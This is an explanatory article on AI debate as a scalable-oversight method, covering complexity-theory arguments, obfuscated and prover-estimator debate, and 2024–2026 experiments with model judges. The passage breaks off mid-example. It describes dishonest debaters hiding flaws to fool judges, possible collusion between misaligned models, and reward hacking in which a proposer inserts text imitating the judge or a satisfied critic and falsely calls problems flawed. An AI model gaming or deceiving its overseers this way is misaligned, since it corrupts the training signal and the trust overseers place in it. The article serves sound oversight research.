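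Defenders also argue that an opponent is harder to exploit than a fixed grader. A proposer that discovers a trick for fooling a fixed grader can repeat it on every later problem. A critic trained alongside the proposer earns a reward for exposing the trick, so training pushes it to learn how. Kenton and colleagues regard their version as conservative because the critic reads the solution before tailoring its attack, so the proposer must write a solution that withstands any attack. They add that the verdicts are accurate only if both models compete as hard as they can. Models that are already misaligned might collude to fool the judge.

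### The answer with the best worst case

Let J(a) be the score the judge gives answer a on its own, and J(a, c) the score it gives after also reading critique c. Training against a single grader pushes the proposer towards the answer that achieves

max over a of J(a).

In debate, the critic picks whichever critique lowers the score most, so the proposer does best with the answer that achieves

max over a of [min over c of J(a, c)].

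Suppose the proposer can give either a wrong but polished answer or a right one, with these invented scores:

| | No critique | Best critiques, no successful bluff | Critic can bluff the right answer down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Right answer | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Higher reward goes to | wrong | right | wrong |

The single grader scores the wrong answer 0.1 higher than the right one. A critique that names the real flaw lowers the wrong answer's score by 0.6, while the best objection to the right answer lowers its score by only 0.1, so the right answer now leads by 0.4. If the critic can instead lower the right answer's score by 0.6 with a false but convincing objection, the wrong answer leads by 0.1 again.

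Debate can therefore work even if the critic sometimes lies and the judge sometimes believes it. When the judge initially scores the wrong answer higher, debate corrects the ranking as long as critiques lower that answer's score more than the right answer's, by a margin larger than the initial gap. Whether critiques do this has to be tested, and critics have learned during training to fool the judge.

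If the critic may also say nothing, and saying nothing leaves the score unchanged, a critique can never raise an answer's score. Any wrong answer that scores above a given threshold in debate would then have passed the single grader too, but many that pass the single grader would fail in debate. An opponent therefore leaves the proposer less to exploit. However, a critique also cannot rescue a right answer that the judge underrates. A rebuttal might, because the proposer then maximizes the score after the critic has minimized it. If the proposer can expose the bluff and bring the right answer back from 0.2 to 0.65, the right answer wins again, provided that no equally persuasive reply exists for the wrong one.

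### What extra turns add for a limited judge

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing they require, to argue how far this can go. They replace the judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, so the judge is the only bottleneck.

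On its own, H can answer questions in P, which a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. With one player, it can also settle questions in NP, where an answer may be very hard to find but is easy to check. For example, H can check a completed huge sudoku without having to fill it in. Plain AI feedback belongs at this level, which Irving and colleagues compare to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the judge must be able to recognise a good answer but need not be able to produce one.

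One reply from an opponent moves the game up a level, to a complexity class called Σ₂P. Suppose Alice, the first debater, presents a smaller circuit and claims it does the same job as a given one. With 30 binary inputs there are over a billion combinations to test, and each further input doubles the number. Bob, the opponent, needs to name only one combination on which the two circuits differ, and H runs both on it. If Bob plays perfectly and can't name one, none exists. This game is the max-min formula with scores of 0 and 1, and a proposer facing one critic is at the same level.

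Each further turn adds another level. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, H can judge every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One such problem is working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. Researchers believe these classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

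Irving and colleagues show how this works for counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must say how many lie in each half. The true numbers are four and two, so if her figures add up to seven, at least one must be wrong. If she claims four and three, Bob picks the second half and she divides it again. After four halvings in total, she is left claiming something like "15 is prime", which the judge can refute by dividing by 3. For numbers up to 1,000 binary digits long, 1,000 halvings are enough. The judge only has to add up Alice's figures and check a single number at the end.

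Irving and colleagues describe this as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. It is still a partial reply to Young's theorem. In this analogy, the opponent helps even when the debaters know exactly the same things, because the judge has too little time to search.

### What the argument assumes about the judge

The theorem does not require a human judge. It treats the judge, H, as an algorithm, and a language model with a limited output length fits that description better than a human does. People matter to the original proposal because they set the standard for a good answer, which a model judge can only approximate.

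The theorem guarantees that for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge exists with which perfect play gives the right answer, but not that any particular judge will do. If a judge consistently accepts some false step, a debater playing perfectly will steer the debate to that step. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges would have this flaw, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and suggested a majority vote among several judges. Voting helps less when the judges are frontier models, because their errors are strongly correlated.

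Even rare errors by the judge can lead to many mistakes by the debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that don't know at first how the judge decides and learn from one verdict per question. It constructs problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is right, but at least some constant times d × k if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answers except for k corrupted ones, it can keep its mistakes to about k plus smaller terms. With d = 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could lead to on the order of a thousand mistakes, compared with about a hundred in ordinary online learning. These are worst cases built for a proof, so they don't show how sensitive real training is to wrong verdicts.

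The choice of judge also bears on the assumption that debaters play optimally. Because a model's verdicts cost less than people's, developers can train debaters much closer to optimal play with a model as judge. But optimal play against a flawed judge includes exploiting its flaws, and a frozen judge keeps the same flaws throughout training. Irving and colleagues also foresaw a cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, so whichever one starts lying again wins.

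Finally, the debate has to end in a claim the judge can check. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never shown. In the software example, a model judge that reads only the transcript can't look up which library version is in production, and would have to guess which debater is more reliable. Mathematics is easier because all the evidence is on the page. A model may even have an advantage there over a person, who might have to check inferences in a field whose terms they don't know.

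### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob must know which half Alice has miscounted. A debater with unlimited computing can work that out, but the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes around 2⁵⁰⁰ steps for 1,000-bit numbers. With limited computing, Bob might know that the total is wrong but not which half contains the error.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could create this situation on purpose. In debates between people, many of them about physics problems, they found that a debater could defend a wrong answer with a long argument containing only a few bad steps, which neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. To build such an argument, the debater picks a sub-claim that would support the answer and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong,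 argues for it, and repeats this many times. The debater doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits that nobody has publicly factored. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but a dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without knowing where the factors are. The honest debater can offer a proof that the quick test is reliable, and the dishonest one can reply that the proof must have an error somewhere. Each debater then says that the other's argument has a flaw but cannot point to it.

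Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this trick, since proving the test reliable is much easier than factoring. They saw no similar sign of dishonesty in the physics arguments, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. If a judge is 99% sure of each step in an honest 100-step argument and treats the steps as independent, it should be only 37% sure of the conclusion. A dishonest argument with one bad step in 100 looks almost the same, and checking one step at random finds the bad one 1% of the time.

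In the max-min formula, the minimum should therefore cover only critiques the critic can find. A critique that would lower the wrong answer's score to 0.3 may exist, but if the best one the critic can find leaves it at 0.85, the wrong answer still beats the right answer at 0.7. Debate also no longer reaches PSPACE if the debaters are limited to polynomial time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can then trust only conclusions in a class called MA. This class is roughly NP with a checker that may use random numbers, and is close to what a single player could already achieve.

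### Writing the argument out, or putting odds on it

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument. In the simplest version, Bob names a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of judgments stays constant however long the argument is.

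Another version allows for questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on caffeine and learning, and excludes a study because she estimates that three quarters of people would find its method flawed. If Bob disputes this, raters vote on the study, and Alice wins if the share who find it flawed is close enough to her estimate. The number of votes needed depends on how much small errors in such estimates can change the final result, not on the length of the review. Even when errors do not build up, the protocol as written requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. Constants in proofs like this tend to be much larger than necessary, so a practical version would use far fewer judgments and give up the formal guarantee.

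Recent experiments with a proposer and a critic resemble the simplest version, since the critic can read the proposer's whole solution. Obfuscation is probably a small threat there, because a solution to a competition problem is short enough to check line by line. For bigger tasks, writing everything out may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation people can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. The debaters then have to break the problem into parts and explore only some, which makes obfuscation a more serious threat.

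In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, which still divides a claim into parts but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each combination of them is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks he set too high or too low, and the process repeats on that sub-claim until the judge settles the last one. Her reward for predicting the direction of his errors is proportional to their size.

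Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true and the whole claim a 0% chance. Alice can't reliably tell whether any of these probabilities is too high or too low, so obfuscation gains her almost nothing.

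But Bob can also defeat a sound argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If the claim is that most studies find a drug works, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study gives the conclusion at most a 4% chance of changing. For a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, and the same 1% chance of error in each step could overturn the conclusion. Alice loses on average with unstable arguments, even correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, and suggest leaving mathematical sub-claims to proof-checking software. A July 2026 revision corrects an error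 in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) uses a simpler game for the same class of problems. Bob either objects that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one sub-claim to pursue. If Alice claims that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, so Bob's objection succeeds and she loses. If she claims that two thirds support her when the majority are against her, she must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick at random from those she counts as support, with at least a 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4 chance of hitting a false one. Over three levels of sub-claims his chance falls to 1/64, and about 200 repetitions would catch her with 96% probability. A full search with 99 papers at each level would involve 99³ sub-claims, or nearly a million.

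In this game, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which can answer questions but can't be inspected. A model judge need not be a black box, since its developer has the weights, but none of these protocols uses that access.

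### From a winning strategy to a trained one

All these guarantees establish that a good strategy exists, but they help with training only if the models learn it. Lechner and colleagues criticise earlier theory for ignoring that step. They expect an AI's advantage over people to come from facts it has learned about the world, more than from raw computing power. They also construct problems that opposed debaters can never learn, but that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating opponent still raises objections, but does so to lead the judge to the right conclusion. This result gives some support for using critics that may agree with the proposer, as in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, although here too the problems are artificial.

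Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models on prover-estimator debate. Both roles started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model and debated reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Larger models checked the final sub-claims and supplied the training labels. The estimator trained on these labels after every batch, while the prover trained by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch, to give the estimator time to adapt as the theory requires.

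Neither role learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the prover's sub-claims were mostly irrelevant to the claim they were meant to support. The estimator gave nearly every claim an estimate close to 50%, even though it had access to the passage.

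Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's assumptions fail for finite models trained with reinforcement learning, and they call the failure structural instead of a matter of scale. They have little evidence for ruling out scale, because all of their models were small and the one with eight billion parameters trained for only 120 iterations. They say the result does not refute prover-estimator debate. Their prover barely changed during training, so we can't tell from it where the protocol's incentives would lead a capable one. They also didn't test obfuscation, since their debates were shallow and they built no arguments with hidden flaws.

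## Whether a critic makes a model judge's verdicts more accurate

Guan and Hou's models had to learn to debate before their debates could help a judge, and they did not learn. Researchers can avoid this problem by using models that already argue well and measuring how often a judge is right with and without their arguments. Sceptics hold that a critic can tell the judge nothing that a good grader would not have worked out alone. If so, the arguments should not make the judge more accurate. A gain in accuracy would be evidence against this view, though it would not prove that debate trains better models.

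### Mixed results in 2024

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test of debate with model judges. Most earlier evidence came from debates about stories that the judge could not read, as in Khan and colleagues' study. The 2024 study had three tasks of that kind and six in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of those six were text tasks, including mathematics, formal logic and very difficult science questions, and the sixth combined text with images. Each task had 128 questions with two possible answers. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued opposite sides for three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

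Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Beating the same judge answering with no help was harder. When the judges couldn't see the source article, debate helped all of them except Gemma 7B, the weakest. All the judges, including Gemma, did better when they read the article themselves, so debate conveyed only some of the article's information.

When nothing was hidden from the judge, the benefit mostly disappeared. On the text tasks, GPT-3.5 did better after a debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. On the image task, the difference was not significant. The researchers gave little weight to the two judges that did worse, because they considered Gemma too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro no weaker than the debaters. Of the other two judges, only GPT-3.5 improved significantly, and its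 result only just reaches significance among many comparisons. A later Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), interprets the study as finding no significant advantage over asking the weak judge directly.

Kenton and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning had prepared these models to answer questions rather than judge debates. They also found that telling judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no difference or made them less accurate. They guessed that a weak judge's own reasoning led it to disregard better reasoning from the debaters.

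### Consultancy is easy to beat

Debate's consistent win over consultancy is weaker evidence than it seems. In the main 2024 experiments, as in the earlier studies, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which ordinary AI feedback doesn't require of a proposer. The researchers conceded that this probably made consultancy a weak baseline.

They therefore also looked at the cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, that answer was right 84% of the time, so a judge that always agreed would score 84% instead of 50%. Debate in which one debater chose its side and the other had to oppose it no longer had an advantage in overall accuracy. The strongest judge was about as accurate as in consultancy, and the weaker judges were less accurate. But with an opponent present, judges were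 much better at noticing when the model had chosen the wrong answer, and somewhat worse at accepting the right one.

Consultancy can also make a judge less accurate than if it had read only the answer, so debate may beat consultancy without improving on that simpler setup. Debate should instead be compared with a single grader, because a developer who uses AI feedback already has one. The 2024 baseline, the judge's own answer to the question, is similar but not identical, since a judge that can't solve a problem may still recognise a bad solution.

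### Code, logic and mathematics

The most direct comparison with a single grader comes from two 2026 reports by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal. The first, published in May, gives results on code and logic. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, published in June, adds results on mathematics.

The code tasks are 976 programming-contest problems with hidden tests. The logic tasks are 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and must produce a fully correct output grid. The mathematics tasks are about 740 olympiad-style problems with known final answers. The debaters are stronger than the judge in every pair, but the gap varies. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles on its own, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. On code, gpt-oss-120B solved 67.7% and its judge, gpt-oss-20B, solved 59.0%.

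The critic can agree with the proposer's solution. After the critic states its view, it and the proposer speak at the same time for two rounds, and then the judge rules.

The researchers score the judge by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge that approves everything. A judge that approved all of Opus 4.6's logic answers would be right 60.8% of the time without having judged anything. F1 is a score for one kind of verdict:

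F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false approvals + false rejections)

A verdict is a hit when the judge approves a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for approvals and for rejections. The judge that approves everything scores about 0.76 for approvals and 0 for rejections, so its macro-F1 is 0.38.

For the larger Qwen pair on code, about 74 of every 100 programs were right and 26 were wrong. As a single grader, the judge approved 69 of the right ones and 17 of the wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.66. After a debate, it approved 71 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones, raising its macro-F1 to about 0.83.

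The June results for all eight combinations of task and model pair are below, with the debaters named first and the judge second.

| Task and models | Single grader | Consultancy | Debate | Debate minus single grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +0.187 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +0.152 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +0.172 |
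| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +0.002 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | +0.010 |
| Math, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +0.049 |
| Math, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | −0.004 |
| Math, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | −0.050 |

The June post counts debate as a success in five of eight cases, measured against consultancy. It then says debate had no effect on "the other two", although it names three failures. The gpt-oss pair on mathematics counts as a success only because consultancy had lowered the judge's score from 0.750 to 0.682, and debate brought it back to roughly what it would have been with no speeches. Compared with the single grader, debate made a large difference in three cases, a small one in a fourth and almost none in three more. In the eighth, the smaller Qwen pair got worse at judging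 mathematics.

The researchers chose these datasets after considerable screening. In February 2026 they had tried BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, and the debate judge's false approval rate was 90%, against 30% for a single grader. They traced this to faulty tasks and tests. One task asked for a series covering 1 to 10 January inclusive, but its test required nine days. Both debaters produced ten and the judge approved, so the test marked the answers and the approval wrong. A review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, so dropping the dataset was reasonable. In May the researchers also argued against using mathematics problems graded only on the final answer, because bad reasoning can still produce a right number. The June mathematics results, which are the weakest of the three sets, come from such problems.

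### Fewer wrong approvals, or fewer wrong rejections

In the three pairs where debate worked in the May study, Elasky and colleagues found that it mainly reduced how often the judge approved wrong answers. Compared with consultancy, false approvals fell by 7.3 percentage points for the larger Qwen pair, 9.2 for Opus and 10.0 for Gemini. These are percentages of all answers, so 7 to 10 fewer wrong answers would be rewarded per 100 answers. Between 26 and 40 of every 100 answers in these runs were wrong. If 30 were wrong, about seven or eight fewer would be rewarded at the same rates.

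The results are different when debate is compared with the single grader. Debate reduced false approvals from 17.0% to 8.7% of all answers for Qwen and from 13.3% to 8.3% for Gemini, but raised them from 16.0% to 18.5% for Opus 4.5. On its own, Opus wrongly rejected 21.0% of all answers, which is about a third of the right ones. Debate cut these wrong rejections to 0.8% of all answers, which accounts for Opus's whole gain.

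An opponent rewarded only when the proposer loses would have had no reason to tell the judge that the proposer was right. The Opus result therefore supports adding a second opinion more than adding an opponent.

The researchers underestimate the harm that false rejections can do in training. They consider false approvals worse because these teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward. But when training compares several attempts at one problem, rejecting a right answer also makes the model less likely to give it again.

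### The dispute over macro-F1

Michael, who had called this kind of critic a scaffolded grader, also objected to the metric, macro-F1, and asked for the accuracies. Macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split. If half the answers are right, a judge that approves half of them at random scores 0.50, and one that approves 90% of them at random scores about 0.40, though neither does better than chance. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, so debate might score higher than consultancy without improving their judgment.

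Elasky and colleagues acknowledged that macro-F1 depends on how often a judge approves, and tested how much this mattered. For the larger Qwen pair on code, they calculated the macro-F1 of random judges that approve as often as the real ones did, which was 79.0% of the time in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. The random judges scored 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of 0.011, while the gap between the real judges was 0.14. The researchers also recalculated the results using Youden's J, the share of right answers that the judge approves minus the share of wrong answers that it approves. Any judge that guesses scores zero on this measure. Debate's lead over consultancy was significant in all five cases that they count as successes, and plain accuracy rose by between 2.5 and 10.9 points in those cases.

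The reply resolves the point only for the comparison with consultancy, but the error counts in the May paper can be used to make the same check against a single grader for logic and code. Accuracy stayed at 83% for gpt-oss but rose from 76% to 92% for the Gemini judge, from 63% to 81% for Opus and from 78% to 88% for the larger Qwen pair, so the large gains don't depend on how they are scored.

### When a critic helps

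All the judges read critiques, but only some of them improved. Elasky and colleagues argue that this is because a critic is useful only if it classifies answers better than the judge does alone and the judge checks the critique.

Scoring the critic's decision to agree or disagree as a verdict makes the first condition easy to see. The critics' scores below are calculated from the published counts.

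| Task and models | Judge alone | Critic | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

When the critic was much more accurate than the judge, critiques brought the judge's accuracy to within about 0.03 of the critic's, but the judge's accuracy didn't change when the critic was no better. Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those whose critiques didn't help, so this more obvious predictor fails.

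For the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. In the three pairs that gained, the judge had checked in at least 91% of the sampled debates. The gpt-oss judge checked 67% of the time as a single grader but only 31% in debates. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 61% and 53%.

The best example of this checking is a code problem that asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or for "No" if none exists. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program answered "No" only for totals below n. Working alone, the Qwen judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, and approved the program. In the debate, the critic brought up the lower bound. The judge then made up a test with three nodes and a total of 3, found that the program built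 a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

The gpt-oss judge received an equally good hint on another problem, but it didn't help. The proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right output was 1, and the critic named that input. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program doesn't have, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

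Whether checking explains the gains in general is less clear. In June, Elasky and colleagues wrote that the judges were "likely just rubber stamping" the critic, despite prompts to verify everything. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it got right) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop must come from the difficulty of the questions, because a critic tends to go wrong on hard ones. Still, a judge that tested each objection should reject more of the bad ones. The May finding about checking comes from one model's reading of the transcripts, which no person has yet verified, and it covers only correct verdicts. A judge can also write out what looks like a check and still just accept the critic's conclusion.

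The two conditions both held in three of the five pairs and both failed in the other two, so they can't be separated. The researchers present them as a hypothesis.

### Would a better grader do as well?

Sceptics would skip the debate and have the stronger model grade alone. Elasky and colleagues came close to testing this on code. They kept the transcripts from the larger Qwen pair and replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, so that the same model was proposer, critic and judge. They also tried a simpler prompt for the judge. Under the original prompt, the judge had to distrust the proposer's defence, trace an example itself, and name a concrete failing input before rejecting anything.

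| Judge | Prompt | Single grader | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | original | 0.661 | 0.833 | +0.172 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | simpler | 0.746 | 0.847 | +0.101 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | original | 0.801 | 0.837 | +0.036 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | simpler | 0.788 | 0.839 | +0.051 |

The debate scores hardly move, and almost all the change is in the single grader's scores. This supports much of what the sceptics claimed. The simpler prompt alone removed about two fifths of debate's advantage, and a stronger grader removed about four fifths, so much of the headline figure of 0.172 came from using a single grader that was badly instructed and weaker than it needed to be. However, the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's score in every set-up, partly because that judge began to produce verdicts that the software could not read.

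But neither change removed the advantage completely. When the judge read one critique and no rebuttals, the gain over the single grader was statistically significant in all four versions, and it was about 0.05 even when the same model proposed, criticised and judged. Young's theorem rules out such a gain only for a judge that makes no errors, and this judge made some errors that the same model caught when acting as critic.

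Another comparison in the table favours the defenders. The smaller judge with a critic (0.847) did better than the larger model grading alone (0.801 at best). A developer who trusts only the weaker model would want this result, though a judge that simply agrees with the critic would offer little protection.

### When one side has to be wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) returned to the older format with newer models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of 100 questions about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. There was no hidden text. Every judge chose an answer before and after the debate.

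GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, a barely significant gain. Gemini 3 Flash's rise from 92.9% to 96.0% was not significant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below chance. This resembles Gemma 7B's result two years earlier, and both fit Irving and Askell's 2019 suggestion, cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

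People did become more accurate after reading the debate, going from 41.3% to 57.6%. The contrast in the title is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers balanced their human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, which left plenty of room for improvement. Most of the models were right at least 85% of the time before reading any of the debate, far more often than people were after reading it.

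The high starting point also helps explain why the debates could do harm. If a judge is already right on 85 questions out of 100, the honest debater can correct at most 15 verdicts, while the dishonest one could overturn up to 85 correct ones. Kenton and colleagues saw a version of this in 2024, when an opponent required to disagree made judges less likely to accept right answers. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments were free to agree, and they objected to right answers in only 1–2% of the logic cases and 3–11% of the code cases. Their judges therefore seldom had to resist a capable model arguing against the truth, as a critic trained to win has reason to do.

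## What happens when the verdicts are used for training

The judges in these accuracy tests read answers from models that had not adapted to them. In training, each time the judge approves a wrong answer, the proposer becomes more likely to write others like it. A judging mistake that affects one answer in ten at the start of a run may affect most of them by the end. The critic adapts too, learning to write whatever makes the judge reject an answer.

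*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias is whatever the judge systematically overrates or underrates. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while true quality stays the same or falls. Averaging eight votes, as Kenton and colleagues do, reduces the noise but not the bias, because the judge repeats its systematic errors in every vote. Debate helps only if critiques shrink the bias or make it harder to exploit.

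### Training against a judge alone

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems. The reward came from a frozen judge that saw the problem and the solution but no answer key. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than four percentage points, and in several pairings it fell steeply. The judge's approval rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. In the worst case, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while its judge's approval rate rose from 62% to almost 100%.

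Many of the wrong answers that the judges approved were fluent solutions with a small mistake. In one, approved by a judge with seven billion parameters, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

When Wang based the reward on the correct answers instead of a judge's verdicts, the larger model gained about five points, so the judge was limiting that model's accuracy. The smaller model had no detectable gain even with the correct answers, so its failure to improve under a judge is weak evidence against judges. However, its accuracy never collapsed when the reward was correct.

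*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found a similar pattern even though the judge had access to the right answer. The judge's score rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early, and the model learned to add meaningless formatting that confused the judge. With a change to the training algorithm and no opponent, training with a weaker judge matched the result of training with a stronger judge and the unchanged algorithm. Debate is one of several possible defences against reward hacking.

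### The Google DeepMind experiment

Earlier attempts to train debaters did not measure whether debate prevents this. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) assigned debaters to defend opposite answers about a story that the judge couldn't read. They measured the judge's accuracy, but because the answers were assigned, they couldn't measure whether training made a model's own answers better or worse. Guan and Hou did train a model to make its own claims, but their small models barely learned to debate.

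The August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues compares debate directly with plain AI feedback. The proposer, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, trains on half of a private set of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The other half is used for validation.

The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, can solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The proposer starts slightly below that level but overtakes the judge early in the run.

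The researchers compare three sources of reward: a single grader, a debate with one critique, and the ground truth. The ground-truth run shows roughly how much the model could improve with a perfect reward. In the other two, the reward comes from the judge's eight votes. The proposer receives r and, in debate, the critic receives 1 − r.

For each problem in a debate run, the algorithm randomly picks either the solution or the critique as the turn to train on. It samples several versions of that turn, continues each one to a verdict, and updates the model only on that turn. About half of each batch therefore trains the model to solve problems and the rest to criticise solutions.

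To track how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, the researchers use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The judge approves TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and it rejects TN wrong answers and FN right ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

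Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training. In an invented example, 70 of 100 answers are right. Early in training, the judge approves 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of (63 × 21 − 9 × 7) / √(72 × 70 × 30 × 28), or about 0.61. Later, it approves 68 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, and the MCC drops to about 0.29. The proposer's average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.92, although the proposer still gets only 70 answers right.

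### Rising reward, falling accuracy

Under the single grader, the reward rose throughout training. Accuracy rose and then declined, while the MCC fell steadily. The proposer learned to insert text imitating the judge or a satisfied critic. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through the run, and almost all did by 60%. It also stated claims with great authority, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

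One late solution was to a problem about a secretary whose boss adds nine numbered letters, in order, to the top of a pile during the day. The secretary always types the top letter. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for any letters that remain.

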